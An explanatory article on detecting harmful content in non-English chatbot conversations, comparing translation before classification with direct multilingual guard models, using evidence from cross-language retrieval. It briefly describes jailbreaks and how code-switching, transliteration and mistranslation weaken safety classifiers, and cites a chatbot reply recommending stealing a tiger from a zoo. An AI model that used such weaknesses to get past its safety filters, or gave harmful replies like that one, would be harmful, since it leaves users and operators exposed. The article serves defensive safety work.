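# Translating first or classifying directly: detecting harmful content in non-English AI conversations, and what cross-language retrieval teaches about the choice

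## What are the two ways to detect harmful text in many languages?

Companies that run AI chatbots usually screen conversations for harmful text, such as threats, harassment, instructions for crimes or encouragement of self-harm. They do this with a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories. Most of these classifiers were trained mainly on English examples, but chatbot users write in many languages. Operators can screen non-English messages in two ways. Translate-then-classify machine-translates each message into English and runs an English classifier on the translation. Direct multilingual classification classifies the message in its original language, using a model that handles many languages. Research papers usually call translate-then-classify "translate-test", because the translation happens when the classifier runs, not when it is trained.

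### Where a guard model sits

A guard model is a separate model that labels a chatbot's inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe. It can check the user's prompt before the chatbot reads it and the chatbot's reply before the user reads it. An exchange can pass one check and fail the other. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks a safe question about how to buy a tiger in America and gets an unsafe reply that recommends stealing one from a zoo. The paper's guard model, built at Meta, treats the two checks as separate tasks because users mostly ask for information and chatbots mostly supply it.

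Llama Guard is a language model trained to write either "safe" or "unsafe" as the first word of its output. Its score is the probability it assigns to "unsafe" before it writes that word. The operator's software compares the score with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, the software blocks a message that scores 0.7 and allows one that scores 0.4. *PGuard* (2026) describes a guard with a calibrated threshold for each category of harm, set separately for prompts and for replies. The guard in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) has a third label, "controversial", which a strict mode counts as unsafe and a loose mode counts as safe. One version also scores a reply token by token as the chatbot writes it. Token-by-token scoring suits direct classification better than translation, because a translator generally needs most of a sentence before it can translate it.

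The chatbot's developer trains it to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get past that training, and a guard model gives the operator a second chance to catch it. Having two layers makes it harder to tell which one failed. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) cites emerging evidence that safety can weaken outside English, and adds that nobody yet knows whether the fault lies in the underlying model, the classifiers around it, or both.

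### One message, two routes

Suppose a user types in Spanish, *Escríbele a mi compañera que es una inútil y que nadie la aguanta* ("Write to my colleague that she is useless and that nobody can stand her"). This is mild harassment, and a guard with a strict policy should flag it.

Translate-then-classify starts with language identification, a small classification task that assigns a language code to a text. *Improving Language Identification for Code-Switched Utterances with Integer Linear Programming* (2026) mentions a widely used tool, FastText, whose ready-made model recognises 176 languages. It should have little trouble with Spanish, but identifiers often struggle with short texts, particularly those with non-standard spelling, and chat messages are often both short and badly spelt. If the identifier labels a Spanish message as Portuguese, the system will try to translate it from the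 wrong language.

Next, the translation system translates the Spanish into English. A good one gives something like "Write to my colleague that she is useless and nobody can stand her." A weaker one might take *aguantar* in its other sense, to hold something up, and produce "nobody supports her", which is nearly sympathetic. The English classifier then scores only the English sentence, so it cannot recover anything the translator dropped.

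*Revisiting Machine Translation for Cross-lingual Classification* (Artetxe, Goswami and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways that translation can hurt a classifier. Translation can lose information, as with *aguantar*. It can also create a mismatch of style, because the classifier learned from English written by people and now receives English written by a machine. Translated text has traits that set it apart from text first written in the language. Linguists call these traits translationese, and they can cause classification errors even when the meaning is intact.

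Direct classification runs a model on the original message, without first identifying its language or translating it. The model cuts the message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary shared by all its languages. It might cut *inútil* into *in* and *útil*, pieces that also appear in other languages. It converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of layers, each of which adjusts every vector based on the others. Somewhere in the middle layers, the vectors come to reflect the message's meaning more than its language. A final step computes a score from them. The operator gets a verdict but no English text for a human reviewer to check.

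This route also has weaknesses, and Artetxe and colleagues name two that matter here. The model may represent Spanish less well than English, or it may represent both well but represent the same meaning differently in each.

Users may also code-switch, mixing two or more languages within one message or conversation, as in *Dile a mi coworker que es una loser y que nobody la aguanta.* This is ordinary speech in many multilingual societies, but a standard language identifier returns only one language code for a message that needs two. *DIVERS-Bench* (2025) tested recent identifiers and found that they do well on clean text but struggle with noisy, informal and mixed-language input. Direct classification doesn't use an identifier, but it is still vulnerable. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) lists code-switching,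 mixed scripts and transliteration (writing one language in another's script) among the inputs that can weaken detectors. The size of code-switching's effect is hard to estimate because most safety evaluations contain no mixed-language text, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026).

### How one model comes to cover several languages

Direct classification depends on a shared embedding space, a vector representation in which texts of similar meaning lie close together whatever their language. The space forms on its own as developers train a model to predict words in text from many languages, sometimes including translated sentence pairs. A rough explanation is that *mill* and its French equivalent *moulin* appear near words with similar meanings (flour, water, wind), and a model with a limited number of parameters can predict both more efficiently by using the same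 internal processing for each.

To test for such a space, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, had EuroLLM, a small model trained mostly on European languages, translate the Estonian word for "skirt" into French. During the computation, they replaced some of the model's internal values with values from prompts in which it was translating "mill" from Spanish to English and from Polish to Russian. The model then produced *moulin*, the French word for "mill". The inserted values came from prompts that involved neither Estonian nor French, so they must have carried the idea of a mill in a form the model could use to produce French.

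They repeated the procedure on 26 snapshots saved during training and found that the shared space forms early. How well a language connects to it depends on how much of the training data is in that language. English made up half of the data for most of EuroLLM's training, Estonian and Finnish around 1% each, and Swahili none. The model largely failed to translate Swahili words. These tests used single nouns, and detecting a veiled threat requires understanding more than single nouns. But *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) reports a similar pattern for whole sentences, with translations of the same sentence converging on nearby positions in the middle layers of larger models. A shared space can also form without English as its hub. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) describes a small model trained on equal parts French, German, Arabic and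 Chinese, which formed a shared space just as models dominated by English do.

A guard model can use labels in one language to classify messages in others. Developers train the classifier on English messages labelled harmful or harmless, and it learns which regions of the space are harmful. A Spanish insult then falls into the harmful region even though nobody labelled any Spanish examples. Researchers call this zero-shot transfer. It is least dependable for low-resource languages, which have little digital text or labelled data for training models, because a message in such a language may land in the wrong place.

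### Why the labels are in English, and what developers do about it

Both labelled data and research are heavily concentrated in English. In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024) reviewed 144 open datasets for language-model safety and found that 113 of them, or 78.5%, are in English only. Ten are in Chinese only, and no other language has more than one dataset to itself. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers and found that English was studied about ten times as often as Chinese, the second most studied language. The gap widened between 2020 and 2024.

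The skew towards English partly reflects who makes the datasets. The five academic and non-profit bodies that contributed most to Röttger and colleagues' collection are all American. Reuse probably makes the skew worse, because 34 of the 59 datasets from 2024 draw wholly or partly on older ones, which are mostly English. A dataset may also lack adequate coverage of a language it is said to cover. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, audited resources for Hausa, Swahili and French, and found no native-language data on self-harm or sexual content in either African language.

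Because of this shortage, developers often translate the training data. In translate-train, they machine-translate labelled English examples, copy each label onto the translation, and train a multilingual classifier on the result. The classifier can then process a Spanish message without translating it, so it counts as a direct classifier, even though much of the Spanish it was trained on was machine-translated.

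Training on translated data is common among guard models that their makers describe as multilingual. The *PolyGuard* training set (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) covers 17 languages, with 1.47 million machine-translated samples and 0.43 million naturally occurring ones. The Qwen team translated its data into 15 additional languages, citing the scarcity of multilingual safety datasets. Its guard supports 119 languages and dialects, so for most of them it presumably relies on representations shared across languages.

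Copying labels is safe only if a translation is as harmful as its source. Kumar and colleagues checked this on a small sample, having people label 50 texts per language in both the original and the translation. The majority verdicts on the two versions almost always matched, with an agreement score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Individual annotators agreed with one another much less, at 0.46. So the translations seem to have preserved the harm, though people disagreed considerably about what counted as harmful.

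The effect of translation errors also depends on when they happen. A bad translation in the training data spoils one example among many thousands, while one made when the classifier runs spoils the message being judged. Artetxe and colleagues' results fit this reasoning. On a 15-language test of logical inference, replacing the benchmark's official translations with a stronger system's raised translate-test accuracy by 3.1 percentage points and translate-train accuracy by only 0.2. However, translate-train cannot supply examples of harm that was never in the English data, such as a slur that exists only in Hausa.

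### Counting the errors

Comparing the two methods requires a few measures, all calculated from counts. For example, a hypothetical test might contain 1,000 messages, 100 of them harmful.

| | Guard flags it | Guard lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful message | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless message | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall is the share of harmful messages that the guard flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful, here 80 of 125, or 64%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 2 × (0.64 × 0.80) / (0.64 + 0.80), or 0.71. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a guard cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything.

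F1 depends on the share of messages that are harmful. A popular chatbot might see a mix closer to 100 harmful messages among 99,900 harmless ones. With that mix, the same guard, with the same recall and false positive rate, wrongly flags 4,995 messages. Its precision drops to under 2%, and its F1 falls to about 0.03. An F1 from a test set that is half harmful is therefore a poor guide to performance on ordinary traffic, and F1 scores from two languages are comparable only if their test sets have a similar mix.

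All these figures also depend on the threshold. Lowering it raises both recall and the false positive rate. AUC ("area under the curve") avoids choosing a threshold by measuring the area under a plot of recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. It equals the probability that the detector scores a random harmful message above a random harmless one, so random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a Meta-led comparison of both methods in 17 languages, uses AUC for this reason. Kumar and colleagues report F1 on the unsafe class, so the two sets of results can't be ranked together.

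A deployed guard needs a threshold, and a high AUC doesn't guarantee that one threshold will work in every language. Suppose a guard scores every Swahili message 0.3 lower than the same message in English. Its AUC is the same in both languages because the messages stay in the same order. But a threshold of 0.5, chosen on English data, misses every harmful Swahili message whose English version would score between 0.5 and 0.8. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) makes the same distinction, attributing its own guard's lead in F1 to a more usable score as well as better ranking.

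### An older version of the problem

Search engine developers faced the choice between translating first and working across languages directly long before chatbot developers did. Cross-language retrieval means finding documents in one language for a query written in another, as when someone types "origin of dumplings" and the best page is in Chinese. The early web made this work urgent, because English made up almost 80% of web content in the 1990s but was the native language of only a small share of users (Goworek, Macmillan-Scott and Özyiğit, 2025, *Bridging Language Gaps*). Researchers first translated the queries or the documents and then searched within one language. Later systems increasingly mapped both into a shared embedding space and compared vectors. These two approaches closely resemble translate-then-classify and direct multilingual classification, and three decades of experiments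 have compared them. But a search engine returns a list, so a searcher who misses one good page because of a clumsy translation can often use the next. A guard model has to decide about a single message, whose author may want it to go undetected. The retrieval findings may not all apply to this task, because one mistranslated word can hide the harm.

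## What has cross-language retrieval found about translation and shared embeddings?

Early cross-language search engines either translated each query or translated the whole document collection in advance. Translating queries takes far less computation, because a query has a few words and a collection may hold millions of documents. In the late 1990s, some researchers thought document translation was impractical at that scale, while others suspected that it found more of the relevant documents.

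### Translating the query or the documents

*A comparative study of query and document translation for cross-language information retrieval* (Oard, 1998) compared seven ways of translating queries with one way of translating documents. Six of the query methods used bilingual word lists, and the seventh used the same machine translation system that translated the documents. Machine-translated queries did somewhat better than queries translated with word lists, and translated documents did better still, though only under some conditions.

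Comparisons like this one have a weakness, because query translation and document translation run in opposite directions and a commercial translation system may be better in one direction than in the other. McCarley's 1999 paper, *Should we Translate the Documents or the Queries in Cross-language Information Retrieval?*, addressed this by training two statistical translation systems, English to French and French to English, on the same five million sentence pairs with the same procedure. McCarley then ran English queries over 141,656 French stories from a Swiss news agency, and French queries over 242,918 English stories from the Associated Press. The 50 queries came from two rounds of TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference, in which research teams test their search systems on shared collections. Each query had a short and a long form, so the two search directions, two rounds and two query lengths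 made eight conditions.

The scores are average precisions, which are higher when a system ranks relevant documents nearer the top of its list. At each relevant document, the scorer calculates what share of the documents up to that point are relevant, then averages those shares. If a query has two relevant documents and the system ranks them first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 0.75.

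| Condition | Query translated | Documents translated | Average of the two | Human-written query in the documents' language | That query plus translated documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French documents, TREC-6, short | 0.2685 | 0.2819 | 0.2976 | 0.3494 | 0.3548 |
| French documents, TREC-6, long | 0.2981 | 0.3379 | 0.3425 | 0.3823 | 0.3664 |
| French documents, TREC-7, short | 0.3296 | 0.3345 | 0.3532 | 0.3611 | 0.4021 |
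| French documents, TREC-7, long | 0.3826 | 0.3814 | 0.4063 | 0.4072 | 0.4192 |
| English documents, TREC-6, short | 0.3271 | 0.2992 | 0.3396 | 0.2873 | 0.3369 |
| English documents, TREC-6, long | 0.3666 | 0.3390 | 0.3743 | 0.3889 | 0.4016 |
| English documents, TREC-7, short | 0.4014 | 0.3926 | 0.4264 | 0.4377 | 0.4475 |
| English documents, TREC-7, long | 0.4541 | 0.4384 | 0.4739 | 0.4812 | 0.4937 |

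Document translation was usually better when the documents were French, and query translation was always better when they were English, so in seven of the eight conditions the better method was the one that translated French into English. McCarley could not explain this, and there were so few queries that a handful may have determined the result. Guard operators also translate into English, so they would benefit if translating in that direction generally worked better, but one language pair isn't enough to show that it does.

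McCarley's hybrid gave each document the mean of its normalised scores from the two systems. It beat both of them in all eight conditions, though it beat the better one by only 0.005 to 0.025. Translating a query distorts information differently from translating a document, so a story that one system ranks too low may still rank high in the other.

The last two columns show whether translating documents still helps when the query translation is good enough. McCarley used queries that people had written in, or translated into, the documents' language as a stand-in for perfect machine translation. Adding machine-translated documents still helped in seven of the eight conditions. However, human-written queries did not always score higher than machine-translated ones. For the short TREC-6 queries over English documents, the original English scored 0.2873, while the machine translation back from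 French scored 0.3271.

### Why one bad word can ruin a query

The two methods scored about the same on most queries. With short TREC-7 queries, their scores were within 0.1 of each other on 23 of 28, and the large gaps tended to come from simple translation errors. For example, one query was about *vol d'œuvres d'art*, the theft of works of art. *Vol* can mean "theft" or "flight", and the system translated the phrase as "flight art".

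A query often contains its key word only once, so if the translator turns the French *vol* into "flight" instead of "theft", the search engine can't recover the meaning. A long story about a museum robbery gives the translator more chances. Suppose it translates *vol* correctly 70% of the time. It will get the word wrong in 30% of queries that use it once, but it will get all four uses in a story wrong only 0.8% of the time (0.3⁴) if the errors are independent. They usually aren't, because a system that gets a word wrong once tends to get it wrong again. But each use appears in a different sentence, and the story will also mention thieves, police and stolen paintings.

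Modern translators still make this kind of mistake. Valentini, Kozlowski and Larivière (2025), in *CLIRudit*, built a test from a Canadian scholarly journal platform, with 357,710 three-keyword English queries and 16,389 French abstracts. In the query "beck, cosmopolitanism, culture", Beck is the surname of a social scientist, but GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, translated it as *appel*, "call", as if it came from "beck and call". When the same model translated the matching abstract into English, it had enough context to recognise the name.

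Valentini and colleagues measured Recall@100, the share of relevant documents that appear among the first 100 results. They searched with BM25, a standard formula that scores a document by how often it contains the query's words and gives rare words more weight. Recall@100 was 0.706 with translated queries and 0.832 with translated documents.

McCarley gives a second reason to translate the documents. Machine translation tends to merge distinctions, so its output contains fewer different words than its input. This is often useful for search engines, which already reduce "steals" and "stealing" to a common stem so that a query for one finds the other.

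Magdy and Jones, in *Should MT Systems be Used as Black Boxes in CLIR?*, took this idea much further. Search engines usually discard very common words, such as pronouns and articles, and ignore verb endings, but much of a translation system's work goes into getting them right. Magdy and Jones removed them from 8.1 million French–English sentence pairs before training a translator, so it learned to turn stemmed French into stemmed English. They tested it by searching 1.35 million English patents with 134 French patent applications. Translating the applications took 13.5 hours instead of 68. The output was unreadable as English, but retrieval quality was statistically indistinguishable from that of an ordinary translator (mean average precision of 0.084 against 0.085). Both scores are very low, so the test might have missed a modest loss.

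### Keeping several translations of each word

The French word *vol* can mean "theft" or "flight", so a translator that must choose one English word can lose the meaning "theft". Probabilistic structured queries avoid this choice by keeping several translations of each word and giving each a probability. *Efficiency-Effectiveness Tradeoff of Probabilistic Structured Queries for Cross-Language Information Retrieval* (Yang, Mayfield and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that estimates these probabilities from aligned text, meaning text paired with its translation. If half of the occurrences of *vol* are paired with "theft", that translation gets a probability of 0.5.

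Despite the name, the method can translate documents as well as queries. The system counts how often each French word *f* occurs in a document. It then calculates an expected count for each English word *e*:

expected count of *e* = Σ over *f* of p(*e* | *f*) × count of *f*

Suppose a French story contains *vol* three times and *cambriolage* ("burglary") once. With invented probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

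| | theft | flight | robbery | burglary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for *vol* (3 times) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Probabilities for *cambriolage* (once) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Expected count in the document | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

"Theft" gets a count of 0.5 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.6. The search engine then ranks documents with these fractional counts as if they were ordinary ones. A search for "theft" finds the story. The drawback of keeping several possible translations is that a search for "flight" finds it too.

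Weighting translations by probability matters because it lets a word's common meanings count for more than its rare ones. A plain word list treats them all alike, and Oard had found that using every translation in a dictionary was typically no better than picking one arbitrarily. But the probabilities are estimated from aligned text, which is noisy, and with enough of it nearly every English word gets some small probability for nearly every French one. Fast search depends on an inverted index, which lists the documents that contain each word, and the index is useless if every document is listed under every word. The system therefore has to prune translations, for example by dropping those below a minimum probability or keeping only the few most likely. Yang and colleagues found that combining several pruning rules gave the best trade-offs between speed and quality.

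Probabilistic structured queries take little computation and perform fairly well compared with full machine translation. *Overview of the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2025) reports results for both, which the organisers ran as baselines in a series of tests with English queries over Chinese, Persian and Russian news. It uses nDCG@20, which measures how well a system orders its first 20 results. A common version divides each document's relevance grade by log₂(rank + 1), adds these up, and divides by the total for a perfect ordering, so the maximum is 1. Probabilistic structured queries scored 0.444 in Chinese, 0.487 in Persian and 0.359 in Russian. BM25 over machine-translated documents scored 0.439, 0.459 and 0.367. The two used different ranking formulas, so small gaps between their scores mean little. The best neural systems scored far higher than either,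 between 0.59 and 0.70.

### Searching without translation

Dense retrieval uses the shared embedding space directly. An encoder, a model that turns text into vectors, converts every document into a vector before anyone searches. It converts the query into a vector in the same space, and the engine ranks documents by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

sim(*q*, *d*) = *q* · *d* / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖)

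Cosine similarity is 1 if two texts' vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The formula doesn't require the texts to share a word or a language. BM25 and other "sparse" methods match words, so without translation they find little except names and terms that both languages spell alike.

Goworek, Macmillan-Scott and Özyiğit (2025), in *What Drives Cross-Lingual Ranking?*, tested whether translation improves dense retrieval. They ran five multilingual encoders on three datasets, once with documents in their original languages and once with English versions. CLIRMatrix uses Wikipedia titles as queries for articles in eight languages. mMARCO uses web search questions and passages in 14 languages. The third dataset, which they call Large-Scale, uses first sentences of English Wikipedia articles as queries for articles in 26 other languages. The table gives Recall@100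 in percent, first with original documents and then with English ones.

| Encoder | CLIRMatrix | mMARCO | Large-Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nomic | 82.6 → 84.7 | 88.6 → 92.2 | 98.3 → 93.9 |
| multilingual-E5 | 48.3 → 19.5 | 77.5 → 94.7 | 93.8 → 93.1 |
| LaBSE | 21.4 → 19.0 | 65.2 → 69.6 | 93.5 → 86.9 |
| mmBERT | 6.0 → 4.2 | 12.1 → 10.2 | 30.3 → 34.9 |
| XLM-R | 1.0 → 0.9 | 1.6 → 1.9 | 4.3 → 6.9 |

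Goworek and colleagues conclude that translation has a limited effect on dense retrieval. Most of the results in their table fit that conclusion, but multilingual-E5 lost 29 points on one dataset and gained 17 on another. Two details of the set-up affect how to interpret these results.

People wrote mMARCO's passages in English, and machines translated them into the other languages. The "translated" condition uses the English originals, so the mMARCO column compares good English with machine output in other languages and doesn't measure machine translation. On the other two datasets, English versions helped in only three of ten comparisons.

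Second, the experiment translated only the documents. Most CLIRMatrix queries stayed in languages other than English, such as Arabic or Japanese, so translating the documents into English often replaced one cross-language search with another. This severely hurt BM25, which relies on shared words, because a Russian query shares almost no words with an Arabic article or its English translation. Part of the advantage that the paper reports for dense retrieval over translation therefore comes from leaving the queries untranslated.

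Large-Scale is the fairest of the three tests, because all its queries are in English and translating the documents puts everything in one language. The three strong encoders scored 0.7 to 6.6 points lower with translated documents, while the two weak ones gained a few points. Chinese articles were an exception, where Nomic with translated documents gave the best result.

### Training an encoder to search

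XLM-R was almost useless for search, even though it is a large model trained to predict missing words in 100 languages and has some shared structure across them. Its vectors did not place questions near their answers. The vectors also strongly reflected which language a text was in, so XLM-R tended to return documents in the query's language.

Goworek and colleagues corrected this with contrastive training. The model receives 16 queries and their matching documents, and training moves each query's vector towards its own document and away from the other 15. XLM-R's Recall@100 rose from 1.0% to 21.2% on CLIRMatrix, from 1.6% to 77.1% on mMARCO and from 4.3% to 96.0% on Large-Scale. Translation could not have produced gains of that size, because XLM-R also failed on English documents.

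They trained a separate model for each dataset, on pairs from that dataset, so some of the gain may come from learning patterns specific to it. A second experiment suggests that this isn't the main explanation. They trained XLM-R only on everyday sentences paired with their translations, at most 1,000 per language pair and unrelated to the search datasets. Recall still reached 68.0% on mMARCO and 64.8% on Large-Scale. Much of the gain came from aligning the languages, and training on the search datasets added more.

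Other training mostly had little effect or made results worse. Training on pairs built around the meanings of single words barely changed XLM-R's recall on two datasets and lowered it on the third. On CLIRMatrix, the same training cut the score of Nomic, whose makers had already trained it for cross-language search, from 82.6% to 31.1%. Training Nomic further on search pairs raised its score on CLIRMatrix by about 6 points and lowered it slightly on the other two datasets.

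The choice of wrong answers in the training data can also matter. The team trained some models to read a query and a document together and judge whether they match. On mMARCO, XLM-R ranked the right document in the top ten for only 16.1% of queries when trained with random documents as wrong examples, compared with 83.4% when the wrong examples looked plausible. But plausible wrong examples helped in only two of the team's four comparisons, so this result is much less dependable than the gains from contrastive training.

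### Where translated documents beat dense models

*CLIRudit* tests translation under more favorable conditions. Machines translate French well, the queries are all in English, and the translator is a capable language model. Valentini and colleagues compared eight dense encoders with several sparse methods, including SPLADE++, an English model that represents a text as a weighted list of words, some of them relevant words that the text does not contain. SPLADE++ with translated documents reached a Recall@100 of 0.864. Of the eight dense encoders, which searched the original French, only NV-Embed-v2 did better, at 0.895. BM25 with translated documents reached 0.832, higher than four of the eight encoders.

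NV-Embed-v2, a 7.8-billion-parameter encoder trained mostly on English, gained nothing from translation. It scored 0.892 with machine-translated abstracts and 0.894 with the journals' published English versions, so it had almost nothing left to gain from better translation. Of the eight dense encoders, four improved with translated documents and four got worse, mostly by one to four points.

The dataset somewhat favours word matching because its queries are keywords that the articles' authors chose, and authors tend to use their keywords in their abstracts. Valentini and colleagues note that strong BM25 results are unsurprising with such queries. BM25 would probably do less well on vaguer questions in everyday language.

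They also varied the translator. OpusMT, a small model with 75 million parameters, produced much worse English than GPT-4o-mini. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100, was 10.8 against 34.4. OpusMT is designed for single sentences, and here it had to translate whole abstracts. BM25's recall fell only from 0.832 to 0.789. The dense encoder BGE-EN-ICL, which can already handle French, scored 0.857 on the original text but 0.760 on OpusMT's translations.

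### Three years of NeuCLIR

NeuCLIR tested many more systems on the same documents. Between 2022 and 2024, teams searched about ten million Chinese, Persian and Russian news stories with English queries, and human assessors judged the results. The organisers supplied machine translations of all the stories, so each team could use the originals, the translations or both.

Early results for dense retrieval were poor on average. *Overview of the TREC 2022 NeuCLIR Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2023) reports average nDCG@20 scores for dense systems of 0.199 in Chinese, 0.198 in Persian and 0.224 in Russian, below the averages for ordinary sparse systems. Systems that combined dense and sparse retrieval averaged between 0.419 and 0.516. Dense systems varied widely, with a few ranking near the top and others near the bottom. They used encoders as different as XLM-R and Nomic, so the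 dense average mostly reflects which encoders the teams chose.

By 2023 the top systems for searching news used original and translated text together, and had GPT-4 reorder the best results. That year the organisers added a harder collection, abstracts of Chinese scientific papers, and supplied translations that were often bad. In the title of one chemistry paper, Google Translate turned the Chinese for "racemic" (describing an equal mixture of two mirror-image forms of a molecule) into "external anti-rotation". *Overview of the TREC 2023 NeuCLIR Track* (2024) reports average scores of 0.301 for systems using the original abstracts, 0.270 for translations and 0.456 for both. The overview cautions that these averages mix systems of different designs. Teams that search both versions may simply build better systems.

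Most of the top news systems in 2024 again used both original and translated text, but the best Russian one used only the originals. A team at Johns Hopkins University built it and also submitted a similar system that fused several searches over both kinds of text. Both systems ended by reordering results with the same two models, which allows a closer comparison. The originals-only system scored slightly higher in Russian (0.593 to 0.585), and the fused one scored slightly higher in Chinese (0.664 to 0.650) and Persian (0.690 to 0.676).

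The two systems differ more in how many relevant documents they found than in how they ranked them. The fused system's first 1,000 results included 99.3% of the relevant Chinese documents, against 94.7% for the system that searched only the originals. The figures were 97.4% and 91.7% in Persian, and 98.5% and 96.8% in Russian, where the fused system ranked documents less well. Fusing several searches would probably raise recall even without translation, so translation may not explain all of the gain. But a ranking score alone would have hidden the gain, and for a guard, catching a harmful message matters far more than ranking it first.

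The same team also submitted simpler systems that separate the effect of translation from that of training. All used ColBERT, a dense model that keeps a vector for each token instead of one for the whole text. Judging by the systems' names and settings, one version learned to search from English text only, and the team ran it on both original and translated documents. Another learned to match English queries with documents in the target language. The table gives nDCG@20 from the figures in Lawrie and colleagues.

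| 2024 collection | English-trained, original documents | English-trained, translated documents | Trained for the language, original documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese news | 0.499 | 0.541 | 0.552 |
| Persian news | 0.541 | 0.605 | 0.607 |
| Russian news | 0.514 | 0.494 | 0.503 |
| Chinese scientific abstracts | 0.268 | 0.377 | 0.373 |

These columns correspond closely to zero-shot transfer, translate-then-classify and translate-train. Zero-shot transfer was clearly worst in three of the four collections and, oddly, best in Russian. Translating the documents and training for the language gave nearly equal scores in every collection, differing by at most 0.011.

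*Translate-Distill* (2024) describes how to do that training. A large "teacher" model scores how well English passages answer English questions. Developers machine-translate the passages, and a smaller "student" model learns to give the translations the same scores. The student needs no translator once it is in use. Over six test sets in Chinese, Persian and Russian, the best student averaged 0.469 in nDCG@20, compared with 0.301 for BM25 over translated documents. When the teacher scored the translated passages instead of the English ones, the student's average fell to 0.453, which suggests that labels made on the English text are at least as good as labels made on the translation. Developers of guard models also rely on labels made in English when they copy a label from an English message onto its translation.

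### Why the results disagree

Most of this evidence fits a simple account, in which translation helps when the translator handles a language better than the search model does. BM25 can't handle a second language at all, so even OpusMT's crude English improves its results. An English-trained ColBERT handles Chinese and Persian only moderately well, and translation improves its results too. NV-Embed-v2 handles French almost as well as English, so at best translation does no harm. On this account, much of the apparent disagreement between *CLIRudit* and *What Drives Cross-Lingual Ranking?* comes from pairing different translators with different search models. *CLIRudit* used GPT-4o-mini to translate French for a strong English model. The other study used a free translation model with 1.3 billion parameters on more than 20 languages, and left many of the queries untranslated.

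This account doesn't explain why systems that use both the translation and the original do so well. It implies that the translation alone should be enough if the translator is better than the search model, and the original alone if it is worse. But quality varies by document, since a good translator can miss a name and a good encoder can place an unusual phrase badly. Two systems with the same average score can fail on different documents, and then combining them works better than using either alone. The Russian results show that combining them may not help when the direct system is already strong.

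The evidence is thinnest for low-resource languages. *CLIRudit* covers only French. The NeuCLIR organisers trained their translators on at least 11 million sentence pairs per language, far more than exist for Hausa. Goworek and colleagues included Swahili and Tagalog, but mostly averaged their scores over 26 languages. They report that dense retrieval improves most on word matching for low-resource languages and for pairs with different scripts. This is plausible, since languages with different scripts have almost no written words in common. But it doesn't show how a good translator would compare with a good encoder in a low-resource language, because having little text to learn from weakens both.

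### Findings to test on harmful text

Five of these results are specific enough to test on harm detection. Replacing "relevant document" with "harmful message" turns each one into a prediction.

1. Translation helps weak multilingual models more than strong ones. The AUC that a guard gains from translating messages first should therefore shrink as direct classification improves in that language, and disappear or turn negative for the best direct classifiers.

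2. Training on translated examples works about as well as translating at search time, and both usually beat an English-trained model that reads the original. A translate-train guard should therefore come close to translate-then-classify in the same language, and both should beat zero-shot transfer.

3. Averaging the scores of two systems that cross the language barrier differently usually beats the better of the two. At the same false positive rate, the mean of a message's original and translated scores should catch more harmful messages than either score alone, whether or not the gain is worth the cost of running both.

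4. Translation errors do most damage in short texts. The recall that a guard loses through translation should be greatest for messages of a few words and should fall as messages get longer.

5. Search tolerates crude translation. It survived the removal of pronouns and verb endings, and BM25 lost only about four points of recall when BLEU fell by two-thirds. If detection is equally tolerant, a guard should lose little recall with a cheap translator or with one that drops small words. This prediction looks the least likely to hold, because "I will hurt him" and "he hurt me" both come out as "hurt".

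## How does detecting harm differ from retrieving documents?

A search engine ranks documents, while a guard must allow or block each message. Halving every score would not change a search engine's ranking, but it might make a guard miss most of the harm, because few messages would still reach the threshold for blocking.

### Ranking and deciding

At least one retrieval programme did require yes-or-no decisions. MATERIAL, funded by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, had teams return a set of relevant documents for each English query. The survey *Cross-language Information Retrieval* (2021) calls this task challenging. Agarwal, Barry and colleagues describe one difficulty in *Beyond Ranked Lists* (2025). Ranking can use any real numbers as scores, but their method of choosing where to cut the list needs probabilities. Their system estimates the probability that each document is relevant,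 computes the expected result of every possible cut-off and picks the best. It worked better when they multiplied the expected number of relevant documents by 1.3 or 1.4, which suggests that the probabilities were somewhat inaccurate.

Researchers can avoid choosing a threshold in advance by reporting AUC or by scoring each system at its best possible threshold, as *Segmenting Subtitles for Correcting ASR Segmentation Errors* (2021) does for MATERIAL. An operator has to choose a threshold before the messages arrive.

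### The same score can mean different risks

A classifier is well calibrated if its scores match real frequencies, so that 70% of the messages scoring 0.7 are harmful. If it is well calibrated in English but not in German, using the same threshold for both languages means a stricter or looser policy for German speakers.

AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* reports that an older version of Perspective, a Google service that scores comments for toxicity, scored a harmless comment very differently depending on the language. The comment, which ended "This is my story, as a gay man", scored 30% in English, 71% in German and 5% in French.

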